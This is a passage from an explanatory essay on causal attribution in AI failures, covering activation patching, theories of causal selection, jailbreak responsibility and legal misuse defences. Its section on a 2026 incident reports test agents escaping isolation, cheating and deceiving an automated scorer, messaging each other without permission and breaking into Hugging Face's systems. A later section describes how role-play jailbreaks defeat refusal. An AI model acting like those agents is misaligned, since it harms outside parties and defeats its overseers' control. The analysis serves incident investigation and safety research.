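Noising gives the main head an effect of 3 − 2 = 1, while denoising gives it 3 − 0 = 3. The difference, −2, is the interaction between the head and the rest of the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small when it completed a sentence with a name. One head ranked first among the model's 144 heads by denoising, with an effect of 2.575, but twelfth by noising, with an effect of only 0.294.

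The interaction is provably limited by the product of three factors: how much the component differs between the two runs, how much the rest of the network differs, and how sharply the later computation curves. Noising and denoising should therefore agree when the prompts are nearly identical. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the noising and denoising rankings of GPT-2 small's heads had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, where the prompts were less similar, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

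However, similar prompts can hide a component's role, because a component that does the same thing in both runs appears to have no effect. When the researchers only swapped the names, four heads that help to detect a repeated name did not rank in the top 26 under noising. One of them had ranked second when the comparison prompt contained no repeated name.

For a single incident, noising is the right test, because AC2 starts with what actually happened. Denoising instead shows whether the component's activity could bring about the harm in another conversation. A negative interaction is a reason to look for a backup and hold it fixed, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested four backup heads with negative interactions, and three of them had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working.

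Ablating many components at once can change what the remaining components do. Removing the 26 heads known to perform the name task lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 4.8, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raised that preference by 1.44 while the 26 were working and lowered it by 1.08 once they were removed. A result obtained with half the network ablated may therefore be a poor guide to how the network behaved in the original run.

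### When to rely on an ablation

An engineer investigating the dangerous dose can keep her interventions close to natural states by taking replacement values from prompts that differ from the failing one in only one respect, such as the drug's name. If the test requires both the main head and its backup to be inactive, she can look for ordinary prompts where both are inactive and use their values together. She should also check the later layers, because distance from natural states at the point of intervention is a poor guide to hidden pathways. A but-for test that edits the prompt avoids the problem of unnatural states because the network processes a real input from start to finish, but it doesn't isolate a component.

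Agreement across replacement values is further evidence. If the wrong dose disappears with zero, with the mean and with nearly all of 200 values from other prompts, the verdict doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one replacement. If the replacements disagree, the head is still a cause under AC2, but she can report less about it. In the example with a rival at 4.5 points, she could say that the harmful token won because the head added 6 points rather than 4. With the rival at 3, she could say only that the token would have lost if the head had added nothing, which never happens on natural prompts.

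She should also predict the new answer before running the test, because many kinds of damage can make a wrong dose disappear. If she thinks the head carries the drug's identity, she should predict that inserting the head's value from a prompt about another drug will produce that drug's dose. A hidden pathway is unlikely to produce that dose by accident. But this reasoning fails if she used a search that rewarded the expected answer, because the search may have found a hidden pathway that produces it. She would then need to test predictions that the search didn't optimize for, such as the answer for a drug left out of the search or a warning that should stay the same.

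## How is one cause singled out from many?

In the earlier four-factor case, a harmful answer depended on an unusual prompt, a harmful disposition, an unlucky random draw and a missing output filter. The HP definition counted all four as actual causes without ranking them. The company will probably name just one of them in the headline of its incident report, and it won't name the electricity supply, although the harm depended on that too. In what philosophers call causal selection, people pick one of the many actual causes as "the cause" and treat the rest as background conditions.

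In the 19th century John Stuart Mill found no scientific basis for singling out one cause and considered the choice "capricious", as Franklin-Hall recounts in *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy* (2015). He thought people leave out a condition mostly because their listeners already take it for granted. In 1973 Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination" and declined to discuss its principles.

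Yet people tend to single out causes in similar ways. The legal theorists Hart and Honoré noted that we explain a fire by a dropped cigarette and not by the oxygen in the air. But if the fire breaks out in a factory that normally keeps oxygen out, we blame the oxygen. In 1988 Germund Hesslow argued that we make such choices by comparing the building that burned with others that did not, and citing whatever was different. This extends the idea of a foil from one alternative outcome to a class of other cases.

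In 2009, Hitchcock and the philosopher Joshua Knobe proposed a more general principle, that people pick the abnormal factor, meaning one that is rare or breaks a rule. In one experiment described in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* (2025), participants consider an office where staff may take pens from the secretary's desk but professors may not. A staff member and a professor each take one, leaving the secretary without a pen for an important message. Participants rate the professor as more of a cause than the staff member, although the problem depended equally on both.

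### Ranking situations by how normal they are

Halpern and Hitchcock added normality to the HP definition by ranking the situations that a causal model allows by how normal they are. A candidate cause passes AC2 only if there is at least one situation, called a witness, in which the candidate has changed, the contingency is in place and the outcome is absent. Of two candidates, the one with the more normal witness is the better cause.

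Suppose a harm occurs exactly when the prompt is unusual and the model has a harmful disposition, so that H = P ∧ D. If the disposition counts as normal, the prompt is the better cause, because changing the prompt gives the common situation of an ordinary prompt and the usual model, while changing the disposition gives an unusual prompt and an unusual model.

The ranking can't separate two factors when either would have been enough. In the text-level model of the deleted records, the records survive only if both the careless line and the user's request are absent, so the two share a witness and rank equally. In experiments with this structure, however, people do prefer one factor.

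### A measure of causal strength

In 2017, Icard, Kominsky and Knobe asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that each of two factors caused an outcome. When the outcome needed both factors, participants gave the less normal one a higher rating (abnormal inflation). When either factor alone was enough, they gave the more normal one a higher rating (abnormal deflation).

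The researchers' measure predicts both patterns. As Woodward restates it, the score of a factor C for an outcome E is

κ(C, E) = P(C = 0) × N + P(C = 1) × S

Here N (necessity) is the probability that E would have been absent if someone had removed C, and S (sufficiency) is the probability that E would occur if someone introduced C where it was absent. P(C = 1) measures how normal C is. The score gives more weight to necessity when C is abnormal and to sufficiency when C is normal.

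If E needs both C and a second, independent factor A, removing C always prevents E, so N = 1. Introducing C produces E only if A is present, so S = P(A). The score is therefore

κ(C, E) = 1 − P(C) + P(A) × P(C)

Woodward writes that this score increases as C becomes more normal, but that is a slip, because it decreases under the formula. If either factor alone is enough and both are present, N = 0 and S = 1, so the score is P(C).

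The table applies the formula to the harm that needs a prompt and a disposition.

| How someone rates the two factors | Normality of prompt | Normality of disposition | Prompt's score | Disposition's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt is rare and the disposition is normal | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.06 |
| Such prompts are expected and the disposition is a defect | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.975 |

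Both rows describe the same conversation with the same weights. A developer who thinks no current model can be perfect might defend the ratings in the top row, while a user who thinks developers should prepare for strange prompts might defend those in the bottom row. Each can then use the same formula to blame the other.

The term P(A) × P(C) is the same in both factors' scores, so the gap between the scores equals the gap in normality. When an outcome needs every factor, the formula therefore always gives less normal factors higher scores. Each factor's score also depends on the normality people assign to the other. If the prompt's normality stays at 0.5, calling the disposition a defect, and so lowering its normality from 0.95 to 0.05, reduces the prompt's score from 0.975 to 0.525.

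The developer can estimate the prompt's 0.01 by counting prompts in its logs. The disposition's 0.05 stands for a breach of a standard, not a frequency, and nobody has a scale for converting breaches into probabilities. The ranking depends only on which number is lower.

In the case of the deleted records, suppose that the careless line is in every conversation and that 2 percent of users make such a request. If either alone was enough to cause the deletion, the line scores 1 and the request scores 0.02, so the measure ranks the line higher.

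Gerstenberg and Icard tested the measure in 2020 with animations of colliding balls. When a third ball needed pushes from two others to pass through a gate, participants usually cited the ball that a barrier normally stopped. When one push was enough, they usually cited the ball that normally got through. Normality therefore affects causal judgments even when no people or broken rules are involved. But when both pushes were necessary and the barriers stopped both balls, the measure wrongly predicted that participants would cite the ball that was usually stopped. They chose each ball about half the time.

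### Normal compared with what?

A frequency also depends on the population measured. Franklin-Hall discusses the philosopher Kenneth Waters's example of a fruit fly with red eyes. If biologists compare the fly with others raised at the same temperature but with a different gene, the gene explains the color. If they compare it with genetically identical flies raised at other temperatures, the temperature explains it.

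The same thing happens with prompts and weights. In the logs of one deployed model, every conversation involves the same weights, so the disposition's normality is 1. If 1 percent of prompts trigger it, the prompt's score is 1 and the disposition's is 0.01. If a tester instead sends a single prompt to 20 models and only one has the disposition, the prompt's normality is 1 and the disposition's is 0.05, so the prompt's score is 0.05 and the disposition's is 1.

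A company that studies only its own logs will therefore tend to blame prompts, while a tester who compares models on the same prompts will tend to blame weights. In 1991 Cheng and Novick found that people do not call a factor a cause when it is always present. An engineer who has worked with only one model might overlook that model's disposition for the same reason.

### Correlation across imagined alternatives

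Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection* (2023), propose that people imagine many ways an event could have gone and judge how strongly each factor is associated with the outcome, which in simple cases is the correlation between the two. They argue that picking the factor with the highest correlation is useful because such a factor tends to produce the outcome in other circumstances too. Oxygen, for example, correlates only weakly with fire because most places with oxygen are not on fire.

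In their running example, a player wins by drawing a colored ball from each of two boxes. One box has 1 green ball out of 10 and the other has 4 blue balls out of 10. For two independent factors that are both necessary, the correlation between C and the outcome is

√[P(A) × (1 − P(C)) / (1 − P(A) × P(C))]

This gives 0.61 for the green ball and 0.25 for the blue one. Under the ratings in the top row of the earlier table, it gives 0.97 for the prompt and 0.02 for the disposition. Under those in the bottom row, it gives 0.16 for the prompt and 0.70 for the disposition. The correlation account therefore singles out the prompt under the first ratings and the disposition under the second, as the older measure does.

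More complicated games show why Quillien and Lucas think people imagine alternatives close to what actually happened. In one, a player draws a ball from each of three urns and wins if at least two are colored. Each urn holds 20 balls, of which 1, 10 and 19 are colored. When she drew three colored balls, participants rated the middle urn highest. This fits the correlations, because the first urn almost always gives a plain ball and the third a colored one, so winning usually depends on the middle urn. When she drew a plain ball from the 19-ball urn and still won, participants rated the urn with only one colored ball highest.

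Correlations based only on the urns' contents can't explain that change, because the contents stayed the same. Suppose instead that in each imagined round, every urn keeps its actual result 70 percent of the time and otherwise gets a new draw. The correlation is then 0.65 for the one-ball urn and 0.46 for the middle urn, which matches the participants' choice. Woodward thinks a simpler account is enough, in which people find the most likely combination of actual draws that was sufficient to win, then pick the less likely draw in it.

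Quillien and Lucas do not intend their account to replace definitions of actual causation. Billy's rock would make a difference to the bottle in many imagined alternatives, but it actually hit nothing. The HP definition excludes his throw before selection among the remaining factors begins.

### Explanations that deliver more for less

Franklin-Hall gives selection a basis that does not depend on human psychology. On her account, a good explanation rules out few possible states of the world and has high stability, meaning that the factors it cites make the outcome robust.

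We can roughly illustrate this with probabilities. Under the ratings in the top row, the harm has a probability of just under 0.01. Citing the disposition rules out 5 percent of cases and barely raises that probability. Citing the prompt rules out far more cases, 99 percent, but raises the probability to 0.95.

Franklin-Hall's account also covers how much detail to cite, and here it agrees with the standard of proportionality. Citing the harmful disposition gives nearly the same stability as citing the exact values of billions of weights, and it requires far less information. She accepts that several explanations of one event can be equally economical, so her account can rule out bad choices but doesn't always select a single explanation.

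### What selection is for

Woodward surveys several purposes that might justify people's habits. One is to find the best place to intervene. If dry leaves are everywhere and lit matches are rare, anyone who wants a fire should supply a match. This explains abnormal inflation, but it is a poor guide for a safety engineer, who wants to prevent the outcome and could do so by removing either necessary factor. Defenders of this account reply that choosing the rarer factor is better for producing the outcome and no worse for preventing it. So if she only wants prevention, rarity gives her no reason to choose the prompt over the disposition, and she should compare the cost and reliability of the available fixes.

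When either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome, frequency does matter for prevention. If two diseases are each fatal, preventing the more common one saves more lives. Frequency also matters for attribution. Without test results, a doctor who sees symptoms that either disease could cause should suspect the more common one. Woodward suggests that people may reason this way even when they know that both causes were present.

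The purposes can also conflict. Suppose malnutrition is never fatal alone, but makes any of a dozen infections deadly. The infection scores higher on the measure of causal strength if it is less common than malnutrition, and doctors would very likely write it on the death certificate. Woodward argues that malnutrition may be the better choice, because without this infection another might have killed the patient, while better nutrition would have protected against them all. He calls such a cause robust. He knows of no experiments on what people choose in such cases, but thinks selecting the robust cause would often be an improvement.

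A harmful disposition that many prompts can trigger resembles malnutrition. Even if only 1 percent of conversations contain such a prompt, at least one of the next 1,000 almost certainly will. The prompt better explains why this conversation went wrong when others did not, but blocking that one prompt would hardly reduce the number of failures per month.

The four factors behind the harmful answer therefore rank differently depending on the purpose:

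| Factor | Is it abnormal? | How easy is it to change? | Would it lead to harm in other circumstances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual prompt | Yes, if few users write such prompts | Easy for the user, hard for the company | Only in models with a similar disposition |
| Harmful disposition | Not within one model's logs, but yes if it breaks the developer's rules | Retraining is slow and may change other behavior | Yes, if many prompts trigger it |
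| Random draw | Yes, if the harmful opening was unlikely | Nobody controls it, though the operator sets the temperature | No, the next answer gets new draws |
| Missing filter | Yes, if the operator usually runs one | Usually the easiest to change | Yes, whenever the model produces something the filter would have blocked |

Abnormality can make chance look like the main cause. If a failure needs a draw that occurs once in 1,000 answers, the draw's score is at least 0.999. Calling chance the cause is reasonable if the question is why this user was harmed rather than another, as in the wrong-dose case, but it doesn't help the company decide what to do.

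### How people divide causation between user, AI and developer

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge invented stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In one experiment, about 160 participants each read one of three versions and rated the AI and the user from 0 to 100.

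| Who chose what | AI's causal rating | User's causal rating |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 62.2 | 82 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48 |

The AI did the hacking in every version, yet when it was following an order to hack, participants rated it 20 points lower than the user as a cause. But-for reasoning doesn't explain this gap, because in that version participants' estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the AI and without the user did not differ significantly.

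Carro and Lagnado attribute the shift to autonomy. However, an order to hack also makes the user a wrongdoer, so the change from the middle version to the top one could partly reflect that wrongdoing. Giving the AI its own goal as well as its own method made no significant difference.

When the researchers reversed the roles, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when the human did the same thing the AI had done before. This recalls Hart and Honoré's observation that people favor free, deliberate human acts when they select causes. Adding a developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but not the AI's, and participants gave the developer a high rating too. When the story split the AI into a language model and an agentic component, participants rated the agentic component higher.

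These results help predict how a jury or the public might react to an incident, but they are much less useful for deciding what an investigator should conclude. The participants read brief descriptions that made everyone's contribution clear, while investigators of a real failure have to establish those contributions first.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorized board, and around 700 took part in activity aimed at Hugging Face.

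*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) names three groups of causes. The agents cheated on tests, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The tests lacked safeguards that protect OpenAI's commercial products. Staff did not escalate early warnings properly. OpenAI lists remedies for each group: training that rewards agents for stopping safely, closer monitoring and isolation, and clearer rules about who can halt a run. It selected these causes mainly to find things it can change.

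Data support some of the choices. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. This is strong evidence of a connection, but it doesn't show what would have happened without those tasks.

OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. That makes the missing safeguards a promising place to intervene. The result concerns a general tendency rather than the July events, and it doesn't separate the effect of the system prompt from the effect of the software. The finding also helps the company reassure customers, since it implies that the product they use is much safer than the agents in the test.

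The missing monitoring is harder to assess. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But in its technical report, the company describes an alert on June 27 that responders traced to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A further alert in July would have prevented the breach only if somebody had acted on it, so the missing monitor and the weak response are hard to separate as causes.

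In the same report, OpenAI selects causes by abnormality when it attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Yet it also calls cheating a common problem in training and reports that agents had been leaving one another messages since May. A combination can be rare even if its parts are common, but calling it rare draws attention to the circumstances and away from the dispositions that training had strengthened.

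The outside investigators instead wanted to understand how the agents had behaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) emphasizes the agents' attempts to deceive the automated scorer in his summary of the findings. The agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

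METR wants investigations like this to examine the "motives" behind such misconduct and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. This focus favors causes that are stable across circumstances. If agents will attack outsiders for a test score, they may misbehave in other ways wherever a score depends on it, and closing the particular security holes would not remove that tendency.

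According to OpenAI, many agents were trying to satisfy a check that its version of the scorer didn't contain. The agents' expectation of this check, which appears in their written reasoning, could have been a cause, though the check itself could not, because it didn't exist. A causal model limited to the test software and the security holes would leave that expectation out.

The investigators' terms of access also limited which causes they could select. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, although Redwood Research's web version of the report gives a period starting on June 26. Both periods exclude the first messages in May, much of the training and OpenAI's response after July 13. The investigators had to treat most of this as background, much as a modeller treats exogenous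 variables.

Other commentators selected causes that mattered to their own readers. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) is written for security professionals, who can improve their own response plans. In TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, a manager at the security company Huntress instead says that the impossible tasks essentially triggered the incident. These choices are compatible, since each factor could have been an actual cause.

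### Is the choice merely pragmatic?

The philosophers Bebb and Beebee, whom Woodward discusses, use an example much like the earlier one about the spoiled milk. When plants die for lack of water, people blame the gardener and not the Queen, although neither watered them, because watering was the gardener's job. Bebb and Beebee worry that if ordinary claims about causes depend on such norms, causation may not be a relation that exists independently of human interests.

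Woodward replies that selection is only one kind of causal judgment, and that we also judge whether something was a cause at all. Whether a poison killed someone, for example, does not depend on how often people take it. He cites unpublished experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which participants gave the preempting cause the highest possible rating and the preempted one zero, regardless of how common each was. Some psychologists think a single mental process produces both kinds of judgment. Even if they are right, the HP definition needs no information about frequency or duty, so norms can affect which actual cause we select without affecting which events are actual causes.

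Selection is also less arbitrary than Mill thought. Woodward argues that it can depend on a goal and still be objective, because once someone has stated the goal, there is often a correct answer. If the goal is to prevent the most failures next month for a fixed budget, engineers can compare a new filter with retraining and find out which works better. They could get the answer wrong, and someone's dislike of the company would not change which answer is correct.

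But nothing in the network determines which goal, population or standard to use. The two ratings of the prompt and the disposition show how much can depend on that choice. Experiments can show that the harmful answer needed both, and logs can show how common such prompts are. Whether the disposition counts as a defect depends instead on what the developer promised, what the law requires and what users could reasonably expect.

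There are reasons to prefer some of these standards over others. If a developer has published a rule that its model must refuse a certain kind of request, it can't consistently treat a disposition to comply as normal after an incident. It can still argue that the prompt was rare, but it should then give the rate and the population in which it measured that rate. Readers could then check the claim and decide whether the prompt's rarity excuses the failure or only explains when it happened.

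## When a jailbreak leads to harm, is the cause the prompt or the model?

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a user sends one, the model answers with dangerous instructions, and the user follows them and injures someone. The developer blames the user for attacking the model, while the victim's lawyer blames the developer, arguing that the model should have refused.

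The prompt is a trigger, an event that sets off a response at a particular time. The weights fix the model's disposition to comply before the conversation starts, but that disposition has no effect until someone sends the right kind of prompt. When a stone breaks a window, the impact is the trigger and the glass's fragility is the disposition, and the window wouldn't break without both. A trigger and a disposition are therefore not rival causes like Suzy's and Billy's throws, where either rock alone could have broken the bottle.

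If we treat the random draw and the missing filter as background, we again have H = P ∧ D, so the prompt and the disposition are both actual causes.

Under the HP definition, a lasting property such as a disposition can be a cause, because the definition applies to any variable that could have had another value. If only events can be causes, one can instead cite the developer's release of a model with this disposition.

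### Why the harm has no unique division into shares

Investigators might accept that the prompt and the model both caused the harm and still want to know how much each contributed. Suppose testers measure how often two models give harmful answers to ordinary and adversarial prompts.

| | Ordinary prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1% | 40% |
| Model B | 0.1% | 2% |

In model A, switching from ordinary to adversarial prompts raises the rate by 39.9 percentage points. With adversarial prompts, using model A instead of model B raises it by 38 points. These effects add up to 77.9 points, but the rise from the safest combination to the most dangerous is only 39.9. Most of the harm occurs only with both the adversarial prompts and the weaker model, so each effect includes all of that harm.

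Changing one factor at a time avoids the double counting, but the result depends on the order. Starting from model B with ordinary prompts, switching to adversarial prompts adds 1.9 points, and switching to model A then adds 38. In the other order, switching to model A adds nothing, and switching to adversarial prompts then adds 39.9. The model's share of the rise is 95 percent in the first order and zero in the second.

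Averaging the two orders gives 20.9 points to the prompt and 19 to the model. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, treats both factors evenly but depends on the model chosen for comparison. If model B had given harmful answers to 30 percent of adversarial prompts, the prompt would get 34.9 points and the model 5, even though model A and its conversations would be the same.

For a single harmful conversation with model A, we can ask how likely each factor is to have made the difference. Suppose that switching to an ordinary prompt or to model B never turns a harmless answer into a harmful one. An ordinary prompt would then have prevented 39.9 out of every 40 harmful answers, or 99.75 percent, and model B would have prevented 38 out of 40, or 95 percent. In almost every such conversation, the prompt and the model were both but-for causes. These percentages aren't shares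 either, since they add up to far more than 100.

The table also shows why testing only ordinary prompts is misleading. The two models look equally safe until someone attacks them.

### An edit that restored refusal in one model and not in another

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured this kind of weakness in four open models. The models complied with 0 to 4.5 percent of harmful requests from a public benchmark when asked directly, and with 86 to 97 percent on average when the same requests were put into four role-play jailbreaks. Qwen3-14B never complied when asked directly but complied most often under the jailbreaks, so a model's refusal rate for direct requests is a poor guide to how it will behave under attack.

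The prompt mattered much more here than the choice among these four models, but all four were vulnerable. The choice of model would have mattered more if the comparison had included a well-defended one. Other AI models judged the answers, and the researchers don't report having people check a representative sample of those judgments.

They also looked at whether the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and measured the average difference in activations. In three of the models, when a jailbreak succeeded, 75 to 80 percent of the original difference remained at the words of the request, but only 9 to 14 percent remained just before the answer. When the model still refused, 26 to 30 percent remained just before the answer. The activations apparently still carried the information that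 the request was harmful, but this information had less influence on the answer. Some of the drop between the two positions is expected, because the activations just before the answer can also reflect parts of the jailbreak that come after the request.

The researchers edited the activations just before the answer to test whether they affect refusal. For each model, they measured how one part of the jailbreak shifted these activations on average, then reversed the shift while the model processed the full jailbreak. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points.

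| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +79.9 | +70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +18.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.0 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.2 | 0.0 |

The edit restored refusal in Gemma but did almost nothing in Qwen3. It also made Gemma refuse most of the harmless requests, so it did not restore the model's ability to act on the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

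Some such edits did make Qwen3 refuse more often. When Chowdhury and colleagues left out another part of the jailbreak, an edit built in the same way raised Qwen3's refusals by 13.9 points. In an exploratory test, they tried a different edit that restored the lost difference between harmful and harmless requests. On one of the four jailbreaks, this edit brought refusal to 100 percent in the other three models but raised it by only 0.2 points in Qwen3. On two other jailbreaks, it raised Qwen3's refusals by 99.2 and 100 points.

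All four models refused most direct requests and complied with most jailbreaks. But the activations that researchers could use to reverse that behavior differed between models, and in Qwen3 they also differed between jailbreaks. The same disposition to comply under attack may therefore arise from several internal arrangements. An engineer who finds an internal cause in one model can't assume that it explains the same failure in another.

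Some of the differences between models may reflect how the researchers designed the edits, because they built each one from the model's own activations and chose its layers and strength separately. In the exploratory test, they tried several strengths on the other models but only one on Qwen3. A failed edit also doesn't show that the activations played no part, because other components may have compensated for the change, as backup heads do.

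The contributions of components inside a network can be as hard to separate as those of the prompt and the model. In a test of Llama on 32 prompts, replacing the output of one MLP lowered harmful compliance by 40.6 points, and replacing the outputs of a group of attention heads lowered it by 34.4. Replacing both lowered it by 53.1 points, less than the 75 points that the two separate effects add up to.

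### The case for naming the user

The user acted last, and she acted freely and deliberately. Hart and Honoré thought people favor such acts when they select causes. The developer had trained the model to refuse, and the user set out to defeat that training. She can't excuse this by saying the training was easy to defeat, any more than a burglar can excuse a break-in by saying the lock was easy to pick.

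To decide whether someone is liable for a harm, courts first ask whether the person's conduct was a cause in fact, usually with the but-for test. They then ask whether it was a proximate cause, meaning that it was connected closely enough to the harm to justify liability. An act by someone else that comes between the conduct and the harm is an intervening cause, and if it relieves the first person of liability, it is a superseding cause. Courts are most willing to find a superseding cause when the later act was deliberate and hard to foresee.

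Ordinary judgments follow a similar pattern. In 2015 Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues asked people about outcomes that depended on two agents. Participants rated the first agent as less of a cause when the second had broken a rule, even though the first had done the same thing in both cases. The researchers called this effect causal superseding, and it occurred when the outcome needed both agents but not when either alone would have been enough.

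They explain the effect by the alternatives people imagine. When the second agent breaks a rule, people imagine what would have happened if that agent had kept it. If the outcome needed both agents, the first agent's act would not have produced it alone, so that act seems less important. If either agent was enough, the first agent's act would still have produced the outcome, so it doesn't seem less important.

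Superseding can occur in a jailbreak because the harm needs both the prompt and the model's disposition. People who learn that the user broke the terms of use should therefore rate the developer as less of a cause. Likewise, if they think the developer broke a rule by releasing a model with a known defect, they should rate the user as less of a cause, much as calling the disposition a defect lowered the prompt's score on the measure of causal strength. We therefore can't use superseding to choose which of them to name as the cause until we have decided who broke which rule.

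### The case for naming the developer

Developers train their models to refuse and add filters because they know that people will try to jailbreak them. That knowledge weakens the argument that the user's act supersedes theirs. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, makes an exception when the later act is one of the hazards that made the earlier conduct negligent. A guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't avoid liability on the ground that the thief acted deliberately.

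Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people can't reliably foresee what an AI system will do, because it behaves differently from humans in unexpected ways. Developers could foresee much more of this behavior by testing their systems, but they currently have little incentive to do so. Rane therefore wants responsibility to depend on what each party knew about the system's tendencies and how responsibly they acted on that knowledge.

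This argument protects someone who asks an innocent question and gets a dangerous answer, but not an attacker, who foresees the harmful answer because she is trying to get it. Her foresight doesn't reduce the developer's, though. If tests before release showed that 40 percent of adversarial prompts succeed, the developer expected such answers too.

The developer also has more power to prevent future harm, because changing the model affects every conversation, while banning a user stops only one attacker.

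But people can foreseeably misuse almost any general-purpose tool, so foreseeability alone would make developers responsible for too much. The argument is much stronger if the developer had a practical alternative. If model A's developer could have achieved model B's rate of 2 percent at reasonable expense and without making the model much less useful, releasing model A is hard to defend. The Gemma edit, for example, would prevent many harmful answers but also make the model refuse many legitimate requests.

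### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Calling someone "responsible" can mean that their act was a cause, that they are morally answerable for the outcome, or that the law makes them liable. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, offers a way to separate the first two. He gives three conditions for an agent who performs an action a to be morally responsible for an outcome O:

- Control: the agent had control over the action.
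- Causation: the action caused the outcome, according to his counterfactual version of the NESS test.
- Knowledge: by the agent's own estimate before acting, some alternative a′ would have made the outcome less likely, or would have left it equally likely but made it less likely that the agent's action caused it.

Suppose the user and the developer both knew the rates for models A and B. The user meets all three conditions because she controlled what she wrote, her prompt caused the harm, and she knew that an ordinary prompt would have reduced the risk from 40 percent to 0.1 percent.

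The developer can meet them too. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains an adversarial prompt. Releasing model A instead of model B then raises the risk in an average conversation by only 0.038 percentage points, while the user raised the risk in hers by 39.9 points. But the developer's choice affects every conversation, so it leads to about 380 more harmful answers per million.

The second part of the knowledge condition matters when harm seems inevitable. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and each is sure that the others will shoot, none of them thinks that holding fire would make the death less likely. Under a condition based only on the probability of the death, none of them would be responsible. Beckers rejects this and holds each marksman responsible, because each could have avoided causing the death without making it more likely. The same reasoning counters a developer's argument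 that users would have obtained the instructions from a rival's model anyway. If that is true, withholding model A would not have made the harm less likely, but the developer could still have avoided causing it.

Under the knowledge condition, a developer who never tested model A might not be morally responsible for choosing it over model B. If the developer sincerely believed the two models were equally safe, it would have expected the choice to make no difference. The condition therefore rewards the ignorance that Rane wants the law to discourage. Courts can avoid this problem by asking what the developer should have known, a standard that Chockler and Halpern also mention for their degree of blame.

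A language model could itself meet the first two conditions for responsibility, since Beckers treats an AI system as having control over any action that results from the correct operation of its program, but the third is harder to meet. The activations that Chowdhury and colleagues measured suggest that a network can register that a request is harmful, but they don't show that it estimated the chance of someone getting hurt.

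Moral responsibility in this sense is weaker than blame, which also depends on how bad the outcome was and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. Legal responsibility can be broader than either. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Legal responsibility can also be narrower, since someone whose act was a cause and morally wrong may escape liability because they had no legal duty to the victim.

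### Misuse defenses in court

Juries sometimes have to divide responsibility even though there is no unique way to divide causation. In the 2025 case *Benavides v. Tesla*, over a fatal crash involving the company's Autopilot system, Tesla argued that the driver should have paid attention and stepped in. Rane reports that the jury found this unconvincing. It held Tesla liable, but assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to the company. These shares are based on how badly each party behaved, and jurors can assign them without measuring how much each party added to the risk.

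OpenAI has used a misuse defense in a lawsuit over ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had become his suicide coach and isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In a November court filing, OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said he had shown signs of risk for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports.

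The company also argued, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, that his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT as a minor without parental permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures.

These arguments address different questions. The earlier signs of risk matter to whether he would have died without ChatGPT. But even if he might have died anyway, the conversations could still have been an actual cause, as Suzy's throw was when Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. The repeated advice to seek help shows what the system usually did, but not that its other answers had no effect. The broken rules concern what he was permitted to do. They also fit poorly with the claim that his use was unforeseeable, since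 a company that prohibits a use has evidently thought of it. But lawyers often plead alternatives that are inconsistent with each other, and because OpenAI joined its arguments with "and/or", it can drop the claim about foreseeability.

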